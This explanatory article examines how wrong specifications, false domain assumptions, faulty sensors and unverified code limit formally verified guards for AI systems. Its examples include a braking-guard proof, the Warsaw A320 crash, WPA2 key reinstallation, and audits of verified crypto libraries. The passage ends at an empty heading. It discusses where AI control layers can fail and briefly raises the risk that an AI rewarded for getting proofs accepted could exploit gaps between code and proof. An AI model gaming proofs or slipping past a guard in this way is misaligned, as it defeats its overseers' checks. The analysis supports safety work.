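# How wrong specifications, faulty sensors, corrupt data and human error limit formally verified AI systems

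## What a verified control layer proves, and on what conditions

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program or circuit does what its specification demands. A specification is a description written in a formal language exact enough for a machine to process. AI safety researchers want to use formal verification on systems that contain AI. One common plan leaves the AI component as it is and puts a small program between it and whatever it controls. This program, called a verified control layer or guard, permits, changes or blocks each action that the AI component proposes, according to a rule that somebody has proved safe.

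The rule is proved safe within a mathematical description of the world. If that description is wrong, the proof is still valid, but people near the machine may have no protection. Researchers disagree about how much such a conditional guarantee is worth. The conditions are easier to identify, and a car with one obstacle in front of it shows most of them.

### Proofs and proof checkers

Testing checks a program's results on chosen inputs. A proof treats the input as a variable and uses only properties that all inputs share, so its conclusion covers all of them, including those nobody would have thought to test. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) illustrates what testing can miss with the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for several months. Users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

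A proof that holds for "all inputs" covers only the inputs in its model. *Safe AI for CPS*, by Fulton and Platzer, describes a car whose acceleration differs from the commanded value by an unpredictable disturbance. (CPS are cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical motion.) The proof covers every disturbance between two stated limits, however unlikely, because an event with a probability of 5% may well happen at some point on a long drive. It does not cover disturbances outside those limits, because they are not in the model.

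Long proofs contain mistakes, so engineers hand them to a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Checking a proof is mechanical, even though finding one can be very hard, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do it. The length of a proof therefore hardly matters to someone who trusts the checker. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic set its model Claude to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for the proof checker Lean. The result rests on 29,511 smaller theorems, but nobody who trusts the checker needs to read them, because they were all rechecked by machine. The checker confirms that the proof establishes the final statement, but a person still has to judge whether that statement is the one they wanted.

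Yao (2026) says in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* that verified code is still so expensive to write that companies rarely use it in production, though language models now speed up the work.

### Why engineers verify the guard and not the AI component

Some researchers try to prove properties of neural networks directly, and they hold a yearly competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams ran their tools on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks that year. Researchers cannot yet prove such properties for the largest AI systems. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants, says formal verification offers a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions", but that current methods cannot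 give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave.

Size is only part of what makes a neural network hard to verify. Proving that a network recognises pedestrians would require a formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image, and nobody has a satisfactory one. Safety is easier to define for the whole car. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers can formally state that an autonomous vehicle must not collide, even where they cannot state what correct object detection is.

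A guard avoids both problems because it doesn't rely on the AI behaving well. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, apply this approach to AI agents that act through software. They represent the AI as a procedure with no body, which may return any action of the permitted type at any moment, and prove that the layer around it enforces its policy whatever action it returns. Because the proof uses no facts about the model, developers can retrain the model or replace it with a far more capable one without invalidating the proof.

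Dalrymple and colleagues give the general form of such a guarantee, which they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings.
- The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the safety specification relative to the world model. A proof is the strongest form; a bound on the probability of failure also counts.

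Without a world model, one could prove only facts about inputs and outputs, for example that a certain sensor reading always produces a certain command. Whether the command prevents a crash depends on the brakes and the road, so a proof of safety must include a model of them. The guarantee can hold even if no one can interpret the AI component.

### From the program to the road

The specification of a guard can mention only what the guard can read and command, whereas people care about what happens on the road. Zave, a researcher in requirements engineering (the study of what a system ought to do), recalls that she and Michael Jackson felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood such basic issues better. Their framework, which they set out in "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997), separates three kinds of statement. A requirement describes the world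 as people want it to be: the car never hits the obstacle. A domain assumption describes the world as it is with or without the machine: full braking takes at least 8 m/s off this car's speed every second. The specification describes what the machine must do at its boundary with the world: below a certain distance reading, send the brake command. The three have to fit together as follows, with D for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement:

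D, S ⊢ R

The sign ⊢ means that the right-hand side follows logically from the left. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, stresses that it must follow with no further knowledge of the environment. The deduction is therefore incomplete if it relies on a fact that everyone takes for granted and nobody writes down.

Jackson's example is a lift. The control computer cannot read the lift car's position directly, but it can switch the motor and read a sensor at each floor, which comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below floor level. After the motor stops, the car rises another 8 inches. A program that cuts the motor when the sensor comes on therefore stops the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. Both figures are domain assumptions. If wear made the car rise 12 inches after the motor stopped, the same program would still meet its specification, but the car would stop 3.75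 inches above the floor.

*A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) shows what happens when D is empty. A traffic light that never shows green in both directions does not by itself prevent collisions, because drivers may ignore it. To conclude that it does, one has to assume that drivers obey the law and that cars work. In the paper's next example, steel walls pop up on red. These would remove the need to trust drivers, but the argument would still depend on working hardware and a power supply.

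A second formula covers the machine itself, where C is the computer and P the program:

C, P ⊢ S

Together, the two formulas give D, C, P ⊢ R, which means that the requirement follows from the world, the computer and the program. A typical software proof covers P and assumes C. The verification boundary separates the code that the proof covers from the code that engineers trust without a proof. The trusted computing base is everything else that must work for the proof to apply, such as the processor, the compiler and the proof checker. Moon and Varshney's design places no trust in the AI, but its trusted computing base still includes the written policy, the model of the interface, and the verifier and compiler of the programming language Dafny.

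Both deductions are objective, at least in principle, and a machine could check them. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, contrasts them with the question of whether D and R are right, which requires an assessment of the real world. Two competent people may disagree on that assessment, and a proof checker cannot settle it.

### Where sensors and actuators enter

D so far lumps together the behaviour of the road, the sensors and the brakes. The four-variable model of Parnas and Madey (1995), in *Functional documents for computer systems*, separates them. Monitored quantities (m) are the things in the world that the system should measure, here the true distance and speed. Sensors turn them into inputs (i), the numbers in the computer's input registers. The software computes outputs (o), the numbers in its output registers, and actuators turn those into controlled quantities (c),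 here the actual deceleration of the car. Each step has its own relation: IN for the sensors, SOF for the software and OUT for the actuators. NAT holds the constraints that nature imposes, and REQ the behaviour that people require. The software is acceptable if, for all values of the four variables over time,

IN(m, i) ∧ SOF(i, o) ∧ OUT(o, c) ∧ NAT(m, c) ⇒ REQ(m, c)

where ∧ means "and" and ⇒ means "implies". IN and OUT are relations and not functions because devices are imprecise: one true distance may produce any of several readings.

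An implication is true whenever its left-hand side is false. Parnas and Madey point out that any behaviour of the software therefore counts as acceptable when IN, OUT or NAT does not hold. If a distance sensor freezes at 80 m, the guard can let the car run into the obstacle and still be correct software. Parnas and Madey suggest writing additional, weaker specifications for broken devices, so that some requirements still apply when the main specification does not.

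The world model of Dalrymple and colleagues covers everything that NAT, IN and OUT cover together, which is all of D. Their "safety specification" concerns effects in the world, so despite its name it corresponds to Zave and Jackson's requirement R, not to their specification S.

### The braking guard and its proof

A car drives at speed v straight toward a fixed obstacle at distance d. An AI component drives, and a guard runs once every ε seconds. The guard lets the car continue at constant speed for one more cycle only if

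d ≥ vε + v²/(2b)

and otherwise brakes with deceleration b. The term vε is the distance that the car covers during the cycle, and v²/(2b) is the distance it then needs to stop. At v = 20 m/s (72 km/h), b = 8 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s, these come to 2 m and 25 m, so the threshold is 27 m.

The theorem is that the car always has room to stop, d ≥ v²/(2b), provided it has room at the start. The proof goes cycle by cycle. Suppose the inequality holds when a cycle begins.

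1. If the guard lets the car continue, then after t seconds (t ≤ ε) the speed is still v and the distance is d − vt. That is at least d − vε, which is at least v²/(2b), because the guard's test has just passed.
2. If the guard brakes, then after t seconds the speed is v − bt and the distance is d − vt + bt²/2. The stopping distance is now (v − bt)²/(2b), which multiplies out to v²/(2b) − vt + bt²/2. The distance left and the distance needed have shrunk by the same amount, so the first is still at least as large as the second. Once the car has stopped, neither changes.

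In both cases the inequality holds throughout the cycle and therefore at the start of the next one, so by induction it always holds. Since v²/(2b) is never negative, d is never negative either, and d can be zero only when v is zero. At worst, the car stops just touching the obstacle. With > in place of ≥ throughout, a gap always remains.

The table follows a car that starts 30 m away at 20 m/s, with an AI component that asks to continue at every cycle.

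| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) | Threshold (m) | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 20.0 | 30.00 | 27.00 | permits |
| 0.1 | 20.0 | 28.00 | 27.00 | permits |
| 0.2 | 20.0 | 26.00 | 27.00 | brakes, for 13 cycles |
| 1.5 | 9.6 | 6.76 | 6.72 | permits |
| 1.6 | 9.6 | 5.80 | 6.72 | brakes, for 12 cycles |
| 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.04 | 0.00 | car at rest |

The car stops 4 cm short. No engineer would design for so small a margin, but the theorem requires none because the model assumes the brakes deliver exactly 8 m/s² the instant the guard commands it.

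Fulton and Platzer prove a richer version with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for programs that control physical motion. Their car may also accelerate, at a rate A, and a disturbance of up to δ may add to its acceleration or weaken its brakes. The condition for permitting another cycle becomes

d > vε + (A + δ)ε²/2 + (v + (A + δ)ε)²/(2(b − δ))

which reduces to the simple test, with a strict inequality, when A and δ are zero. With A = 2 m/s² and δ = 0.5 m/s², the threshold at 20 m/s rises from 27 m to about 29.4 m. They then let a reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and reward, drive the car, but offer it only those actions that pass the proved test. The learned controller never enters an unsafe state, during training or afterwards, as long as the equations for the car's motion are accurate.

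The same style of proof also works for systems that involve no physics. *Tether* (2026) describes a policy engine for AI agents in which a language model tries to prove in Lean that the policy never allows a forbidden state, such as secret data reaching the agent's context. The proof is by induction on the agent's sequence of actions, so if it succeeds, it covers sequences of any length.

All these theorems establish safety properties, meaning that something bad never happens. A liveness property, meaning that something good eventually happens, needs a separate proof. For example, a guard that braked at every cycle would satisfy the braking theorem even though the car would never reach its destination.

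### What the braking proof takes as given

The proof relies on several assumptions. A program called a runtime monitor can check some of them while the car is driving and switch to a fallback controller if one fails, but others must hold before the car sets off.

- Braking force: case 2 puts the speed after t seconds at v − bt. The brakes must therefore deliver at least b, from the moment of the command, on whatever surface the car is driving on.
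- Distance reading: the guard tests a number in a register, and the proof treats that number as the true distance. It treats the speed reading the same way, and it assumes that the obstacle stays put.
- Stored constants: the b and ε in the guard's memory must be the ones that describe this car and this computer.
- Working computer: the processor must execute the guard as written and finish every cycle within ε seconds. The compiler and the proof checker must also be sound.
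- Correct installation: every command to the motor and brakes must pass through the guard, and someone must switch it on while the car still has room to stop. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) deals with the same weak point in AI agents, where a developer announces a guardrail and then skips it or configures it wrongly.

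## Wrong requirements and false assumptions about the world

People choose a guard's requirement, specification and domain assumptions, and a proof checker works with whatever they choose. These choices can be wrong in at least five ways. Attempting a proof exposes one of these errors, but the checker can accept a proof despite the other four.

### Five errors that a proof can rest on

The requirement may leave out a harm. The braking guard must keep the car from hitting the obstacle in front of it. Suppose a second car follows 15 m behind, also at 20 m/s, and its driver takes 1 s to react and then brakes just as hard. The second car covers 20 m before it starts to brake, so it needs 20 m more than the first car to stop. The gap is only 15 m, so the second car hits the first. R is true and D, S ⊢ R holds, but R does not cover traffic behind the car.

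A specification can be too weak to imply the requirement. Suppose an engineer forgets the distance that the car covers during a cycle and writes the test as d ≥ v²/(2b), without the term vε. A programmer can implement that test and prove the code correct, so C, P ⊢ S holds, but D, S ⊢ R does not. If the car is 25 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, the test allows one more cycle, so the car starts to brake at 23 m and hits the obstacle at √(400 − 2 × 8 × 23) ≈ 5.7 m/s. An attempt to prove R from D and S would fail here. The error survives when a team proves only that the program meets S and checks the step from S to R informally. Researchers have found specifications that were too weak in libraries that had passed verification.

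A domain assumption can be false. If full braking gives a deceleration of only 4 m/s², instead of the 8 m/s² assumed in D, the car crashes even though both deductions remain valid.

Axioms can also contradict one another, and then they prove everything. Suppose D contains three statements by different engineers:

- Full braking always gives at least 8 m/s².
- On a wet road, full braking gives at most 4 m/s².
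- This car once braked fully on a wet road.

Let P be the claim that the car's braking on that occasion reached 8 m/s². The first axiom implies P, and the other two imply not-P. If P is true, then "P or Q" is true for any Q. Since P is also false, Q must be true. The axioms therefore prove that the car never hits the obstacle, even with a guard that never brakes, and also that the car always hits it.

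Deleting the third axiom removes the contradiction, but the first two still imply that the car never brakes fully on a wet road, a problem that is harder to notice. Every theorem about full braking on a wet road then has a vacuous proof, because the axioms rule out its conditions. An engineer can rule out a contradiction by finding one situation in which all the axioms hold, but this doesn't show that they are true of the actual car.

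An assumption may become false over time, or hold in one place but not another. Tyres wear, so a car that braked at 8 m/s² when new may brake at only 7 m/s² a few years later. Easterbrook gives the example of a password system that keeps strangers out of a building. The system works only if people remember their passwords and keep them secret. That may be true in an office but not in a care home, where residents who can't remember their passwords share them.

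In 1991, the American Patriot missile defence system was used in conditions that violated two assumptions in its specification. According to *Software Horror Stories*, an online collection of software failures, the system was specified to track aircraft during 14 hours of continuous running, but in the Gulf War its users ran it for about 100 hours against missiles flying at Mach 6. Its clock error grew as it ran, and had reached 0.36 s. A missile at that speed, roughly 2 km/s, covers about 700 m in that time. After 14 hours the error would have been about 0.05 s, in which an aircraft flying at 300 m/s covers 15 m. The system failed to track a Scud missile, which hit a barracks in Dhahran and killed 28 people.

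### The braking guard on a wet road

Put the car at exactly 27 m from the obstacle, at 20 m/s, on a wet road where full braking gives 4 m/s². The guard assumes 8, so its threshold is 27 m and it permits another cycle. A tenth of a second later the car is at 25 m and the guard brakes. At 8 m/s² those 25 m would be just enough. At 4 m/s² the car needs 50 m, and it reaches the obstacle at

√(20² − 2 × 4 × 25) = √200 ≈ 14.1 m/s,

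which is about 51 km/h.

The proof is valid, but the theorem applies only if the brakes deliver a deceleration of at least 8 m/s², and on this road they deliver less.

The same calculation works for other errors in b. The guard leaves the car v²/(2b) of room in the worst case. If the brakes really deliver b′, which is less than b, the car arrives at the obstacle at a speed of

v√(1 − b′/b).

| True braking (m/s²) | Shortfall | Speed at the obstacle (m/s) |
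|---|---|---|
| 8.00 | none | 0.0 |
| 7.92 | 1% | 2.0 |
| 7.20 | 10% | 6.3 |
| 6.00 | 25% | 10.0 |
| 4.00 | 50% | 14.1 |

Impact speed grows with the square root of the shortfall, so small errors cause surprisingly fast impacts. A shortfall of 1% produces an impact at about 7 km/h, and a shortfall of 10% produces one at 23 km/h. This is partly because the simple guard has no margin.

Engineers could set b to 4 from the start. The threshold at 20 m/s would then rise to 52 m, and the car would brake that early on dry roads too. Fulton and Platzer's guard, which allows for a disturbance δ that weakens the brakes, involves the same trade-off. It covers this road only if somebody has set δ to at least 4 m/s², and ice would require a larger δ. Either way, a person has to decide which roads the proof should cover.

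### Warsaw, 1993

An airliner's computers cannot directly measure whether the aircraft is on the ground, so they infer it from other measurements. On 14 September 1993, the computers on a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landing in Warsaw with 70 people on board made that inference too late. Nobody had formally verified the software, but it behaved as its designers had specified, so proving that it met its specification would not have prevented the delay.

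An A320 slows on the runway using ground spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. The spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and reduce their lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels. The reversers direct engine thrust forwards. Spoilers or reversers could cause a crash if they deployed fully in flight, so the landing logic locks them until it detects a landing. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) gives the conditions for unlocking them. The spoilers extend if each main landing gear leg carries at least 6,300 kg, or if the wheels on both legs turn faster than 72 knots. The reversers depend only on the load on both legs. The crew could not override either lock.

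Leaving the reversers aside, the domain assumption behind this logic is

on the ground ⇔ (load on both legs) ∨ (wheel speed on both legs)

where ⇔ means "exactly when". It combines two claims. If the right-hand side guarantees that the aircraft is on the ground, the spoilers cannot extend in the air. If being on the ground guarantees the right-hand side, they will extend after every landing. In Warsaw the second claim was false for nine seconds.

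The tower had warned the crew of windshear, a sudden change of wind. Following Lufthansa's manual, they flew about 20 knots faster than normal. As a weather front crossed the airport, the wind shifted behind the aircraft, and the tailwind at touchdown was 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The pilot banked slightly to the right to counter a crosswind, so the right landing gear touched first, 770 m along the 2,800 m runway. The nose wheel followed three seconds later.

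The crew believed that both main legs were down. The pilot tried the wheel brakes, which did not work, and asked his colleague for help. The wings were still carrying much of the aircraft's weight of about 58.9 tonnes, and the spoiler logic needed 6.3 tonnes on each main leg. The spoilers exist to press the wheels onto the runway, but this condition required the wheels to be pressed down already. The wheel-speed condition was meant to provide another way to trigger the spoilers, but it also had to be met on both legs, and the runway was covered with water, on which tyres can slide without gripping.

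The left landing gear registered contact nine seconds after the right, 1,525 m along the runway. The spoilers were fully out two seconds later, and the wheel brakes began to work after about four seconds. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots, hit an embankment 90 m further on and caught fire. One pilot and one passenger died.

By a rough calculation, the aircraft would have stopped about 200 m before the end of the runway if it had braked from first contact, without the delay. It was then moving at 170 knots over the ground, and at the rollout's average deceleration of about 2.1 m/s², it would have needed about 1,820 m to stop. The real distance would have been longer, because tyres grip less while the wings carry much of the weight.

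Still, the Main Commission put the crew's decisions first among the causes. They had landed too fast, too far along the runway and with too much tailwind, when they could have aborted the landing. The design of the braking logic contributed, as did an operations manual that gave no landing distances for the higher approach speed. The commission recommended that Airbus look into a way for pilots to override the logic and deploy spoilers and reversers in an emergency.

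### The security proofs of WPA2

WPA2, a protocol that encrypts Wi-Fi traffic, works in two stages. First, a device and an access point exchange four messages, called the four-way handshake, to establish a fresh shared key. A second protocol then encrypts each message using that key and a number called a nonce, which must never repeat while the key stays the same. Researchers had proved both stages secure, but in 2017, after WPA2 had been in use for more than a decade, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that attackers could break its protection.

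The gap lay between the two proofs. Let K be the statement that only the two parties know the key, N that no nonce occurs twice with the same key, and M that outsiders can neither read nor forge messages. In simplified form, the proofs established

handshake ⊢ K

encryption, K, N ⊢ M

Together, the two proofs show that messages are protected only if a device never uses the same nonce twice with the same key. A device restarts its nonces whenever it installs a key, so reinstalling a key it has already used makes it repeat them. The model behind the handshake proof covered how the parties agree on a key but not when they install it, so the proof did not rule out a second installation. The encryption proof assumed that nonces would not repeat. In the basic form of the key reinstallation attack, the key itself stays secret, as the handshake proof showed.

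Together, the proved properties were too weak to imply the requirement. *Modelling of 802.11 4-Way handshake attacks and analysis of security properties* raises the question of whether an attack succeeds because a product violates a required property or because the required properties are insufficient. In this case, the standard allowed a device to install the same key twice, so a manufacturer could follow it and still ship a vulnerable product. Vanhoef's white paper, *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, reports that every Wi-Fi device was vulnerable to some variant of the attack.

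Closing the gap took a much larger model. The standard runs to more than three thousand pages, and its mechanisms interact so closely that they are hard to analyse separately. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (2020) therefore models the handshake together with the encryption protocol, the handshake for group keys and a sleep mode. Formal analyses of this type traditionally treat encryption as perfect, but this one lets the attacker exploit a repeated nonce. The model reproduces the key-reinstallation attacks when countermeasures are left out. The paper also proves that the keys stay secret under certain countermeasures that Vanhoef and Piessens had proposed. Manufacturers had been shipping patches to the core protocol since 2017, but until this analysis nobody had a formal argument that they worked.

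### How common such errors are

The best-known figures come from the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator. It analysed 34 incidents involving control systems and classified the primary cause of each by the phase of the system's life in which the error arose. *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector* (Brazendale, 1995) gives the percentages, from which the counts can be calculated.

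| Phase | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 15 | 44.1% |
| Changes after commissioning | 7 | 20.6% |
| Design and implementation | 5 | 14.7% |
| Operation and maintenance | 5 | 14.7% |
| Installation and commissioning | 2 | 5.9% |

Some of the specifications were inadequate because nobody had analysed the hazards of the equipment thoroughly enough. In other cases, nobody had considered how a critical failure of the control system would affect the specification. Brazendale warns that the sample is too small to be statistically significant. It is also old. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) reprints the 1995 analysis unchanged but maintains that its findings still apply.

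Nancy Leveson, an engineer who has studied the safety of software-controlled systems for about forty years, holds that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. She has examined hundreds of these accidents and knows of none in which programmers wrongly implemented requirements that were correct, complete and safe. If she is right, proving that code meets its specification would have prevented hardly any of them.

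Tony Hoare, a pioneer of program proof, came to a partly similar view in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996). He cites Donald MacKenzie's analysis of several thousand deaths that investigators had reliably attributed to dependence on computers. Software errors caused only about ten of them, mostly through wrong doses in radiation therapy. This supports Leveson's view that coding errors cause few deaths, but it does not show that bad requirements caused the rest, since broken hardware or an operator's mistake can also cause a computer-related death.

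*Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, a NASA paper by Prokop, classifies 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023, nine in ten of them in aerospace. Ten, or 18%, were caused by traditional programming errors. These include the lethal doses given to patients by the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine and the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. In 22 incidents, or 40%, the software lacked code for a situation that arose, a category that includes missing requirements. Errors in configuration data accounted for another 16%.

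Much of the disagreement is about how to count, because a tally puts each failure under a single cause even when two descriptions of it are accurate. The Patriot failure is on Prokop's list of programming errors because a rounding error made the clock drift, but the program was also being used for far longer than its specification called for. Ariane 5 is on the list because a number overflowed during a conversion. Leveson points out that the same software had been safe in Ariane 4, and that the trouble began when engineers reused it in a different rocket.

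In 2007 the computers of F-22 fighters crashed as the aircraft crossed the international date line. One can argue that the requirements should have mentioned the date line. Prokop doubts that people write requirements in such detail in practice, and asks whether a realistic test would have been a better way to find the error. Leveson's claim becomes true almost by definition if every fault that a fuller requirement might have prevented counts as a requirements error.

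The figures support the weaker claim that missing or wrong requirements cause more incidents than coding errors do. Even this is tentative, because HSE's sample is small and Prokop deliberately did not look for root causes. Specification errors should account for a larger share of incidents when the guard is verified. If proofs had prevented all five design and implementation incidents in HSE's sample, specification errors would make up 15 of the remaining 29, or 52%.

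### A guard that excludes bad rules from its guarantee

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes Agentic Redux, a guard for groups of language-model agents. Suppose two agents share a budget of $100,000, and one is about to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. If each has access only to its own part of the accounts, both may go ahead and together overspend by $5,000.

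In Agentic Redux the agents can only propose actions. A central program, the meta-agent, has access to the whole state of the system and accepts a change only if every invariant, a condition that must always be true, would still hold. Here the invariant is that spending never exceeds $100,000, so the meta-agent would accept one purchase and refuse the other. Sterling proves that the invariants hold whatever the agents propose, even if a model hallucinates or an attacker has manipulated it. A second theorem guarantees a faithful record of every decision.

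Sterling explicitly leaves poorly specified invariants out of scope. The system will enforce such a rule even if it does not express the policy people wanted. Suppose the budget rule limits total payments made. An agent could then sign a $200,000 contract payable next year. The meta-agent would accept the contract because no payment has been made and the invariant still holds.

The quality of the invariants therefore matters a great deal. To produce them, a human expert first describes the field of work in an ontology, a structured catalogue of its objects, processes and rules. A language model then derives invariants from the catalogue and turns them into code, and people clarify the catalogue if the results look wrong. Sterling has found language models good at deriving invariants, but the theorems do not cover that step. Reviewers can catch some of the mistakes if they check the rules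 as well as the proof.

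## Defects found in software and neural networks that had been verified

Several researchers have looked for defects in software that its developers had already verified, and recorded where each one was. Most were in code that nobody had tried to prove correct, and the rest were in specifications, proofs and verification tools. The audits with published counts report no case in which properly proved code broke its own specification. Proofs about neural networks have a further weakness, because they usually assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers.

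### Thirteen vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries

The company Cryspen publishes libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries that the messaging app Signal and other projects depend on. Parts of libcrux come with proofs in F*, a language for writing programs and proofs about them. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), which calls the company CE Labs, reports thirteen vulnerabilities in the two libraries, nine in unverified code and four in verified specifications and proofs. Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, sells cryptographic audits and was in a bitter public dispute with Cryspen, but the code is open and anyone can check the defects.

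The nine defects in unverified code include the most dangerous ones. hpke-rs numbers its encrypted messages with a 32-bit counter, which silently returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. The library then reused nonces, the same fault that broke WPA2. Another function skipped a mandatory check on keys received from outside, so an attacker could force the shared secret to be zero. A third defect caused decryption failures in Signal because it made libcrux give wrong results on some processors, where different versions of the code ordered bytes differently.

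One of the four errors inside the boundary concerns rounding. ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on secret keys that should withstand quantum computers, works with whole numbers from 0 to 3,328. To save space, the sender compresses some of these numbers to d bits. The receiver expands a compressed number y by multiplying it by 3,329, dividing by 2^d and rounding to the nearest whole number. Whole-number division on a computer drops the remainder, so programmers add half the divisor first. With ⌊ ⌋ for dropping the remainder, the two versions were:

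Standard: ⌊(3329y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋

Cryspen's specification: ⌊(3329y + 1664) / 2^d⌋

The number 1,664 is half of 3,329, rounded down. It is correct for compression, which divides by 3,329, but the specification mistakenly used it for expansion too. With d = 4, the standard expands y = 1 to 208 and y = 0 to 0, while the specification expands them to 312 and 104.

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* states that the two formulas disagree on every input for all five values of d that it lists. This is true when d is 1, 4, 5 or 10, but when d is 11 the formulas disagree on only 640 of the 2,048 inputs.

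The program in libcrux used the correct formula, so the mistake in the specification did not affect users. Because the program and the specification disagreed, no sound proof could have shown that they matched, and trying to prove it would have exposed the mistake. But the build settings made F* accept this module's proofs without checking them, while the project's status table listed the module as fully verified.

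A similar problem arose with a false lemma about a function that reads 12-bit numbers. These numbers range from 0 to 4,095, but the lemma restricted them to 0 or 1, apparently because a developer had copied it from the function for 1-bit numbers. Like the contradictory axioms about wet roads, a false lemma can be used to prove false theorems. F* failed to reject the lemma because the default settings skipped modules that were slow to verify, the proof procedure accepted every goal in that mode, and no automated script in the repository ever turned on the full check.

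In the third error, the specification of ML-KEM encryption left out a mathematical transformation and added two quantities in incompatible forms. The program again did the calculation correctly. The fourth error was a wrong specification of multiplication in ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. Cryspen had taken statements about certain Intel processor instructions as axioms, and the error made the proofs that used them unsound.

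Kobeissi groups the defects into five types of failure at the verification boundary. The same types appeared in Amazon's verified cryptographic library. The projects differed in how well they documented their proofs, ran them automatically and told users what the proofs covered.

### The developers' account

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied to the first disclosures in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), before Symbolic Software had published the errors in the specifications. He argues that proofs eliminate whole classes of bugs and let reviewers concentrate on what remains. His main evidence is HACL*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use. Its developers generated 135,000 lines of C from verified code, and a further 1,800 lines of unverified C, about 1.3% of the total, connect that code to each platform. In nine years, the developers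 found errors in the specifications twice, and users reported bugs in the unverified C more often than that.

The later findings do not refute that argument, since nine of Kobeissi's thirteen defects were also in unverified code. They do weaken two of Bhargavan's other claims.

"So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code," Bhargavan wrote of libcrux. Within a month, Symbolic Software had reported errors in libcrux's specifications. The programs concerned were correct where the specifications were wrong. One can therefore defend Bhargavan's statement by counting only programs as code, though this defence is weak for modules whose proofs F* had never checked.

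Bhargavan also wrote that the repository carefully documents what has been proved, and that all the code must be reverified before any change is merged. The status table and the skipped modules contradict both statements. According to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, F* checks the proofs for only 58.4% of the deployed ML-KEM code. Bhargavan later conceded to The Register that Cryspen "did not do great" with its security advisories.

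Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports five more bugs, found in three related projects. One of the projects is Bertie, an implementation of the protocol that secures web traffic. Researchers had studied Bertie with formal methods.

A boundary can also be hard to locate. Cryspen's developers write in the programming language Rust, and a tool called hax translates their programs into F* for proof. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) constructs five programs that each have a security flaw but compile, pass their tests and go through hax without a warning. In some, the F* version behaves differently from the Rust program, so a proof about one is little evidence about the other. Nobody has reported such a flaw in a released library. The risk is greater when the programmer may be hostile, or is an AI system rewarded for getting proofs accepted.

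### Three distributed systems and a compiler

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found by reading and testing the code of IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems in which several computers keep shared data consistent. Eleven were in the shim, the unverified layer that connects the proved code to the network and the disk. In Chapar, for example, the proof assumed that the network never delivers a packet twice, but the real protocol could, and a duplicate could make the data inconsistent. Three bugs were in specifications and two in the verification tools.

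Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in verified systems, but none were in the protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right and which the developers had proved correct. The bugs were mostly in parts that the proofs relied on but did not cover. The researchers wrote tools to test those parts, and the tools automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

The best evidence of the defects that proofs prevent comes from compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, a generator of random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. This uncovered more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program.

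The testing tool Csmith found errors in CompCert, a compiler with a proof that its output behaves like its input. Six were wrong-code errors in the front end, which the developers had not verified at the time. Two more errors arose because the formal model of the PowerPC processor set no limit on the size of a number that has to fit into 16 bits. A later tool in the chain caught the oversized numbers. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the front end. After about six years of processor time, Csmith had found no wrong-code errors in the new version, and CompCert was the only compiler tested for which this was true. The other compilers all had errors in their optimisation stages, which are part of what CompCert's proof covered.

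| Audit | Unverified code | Specifications, proofs and models | Verification tools | Proved code that broke its specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kobeissi: libcrux, hpke-rs | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Fonseca and colleagues: three distributed systems | 11 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Yang and colleagues: CompCert (without crashes) | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last column are good evidence that proofs work, but the column doesn't show how often verified systems fail in use, because the auditors looked where they expected trouble and counted bugs rather than measuring a failure rate. Proofs may also have shifted defects to the easy parts of a program only in a relative sense. If the hardest parts are free of bugs, any that remain will be in the easy parts, even if there are no more of them there than before.

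### Bugs in the tools

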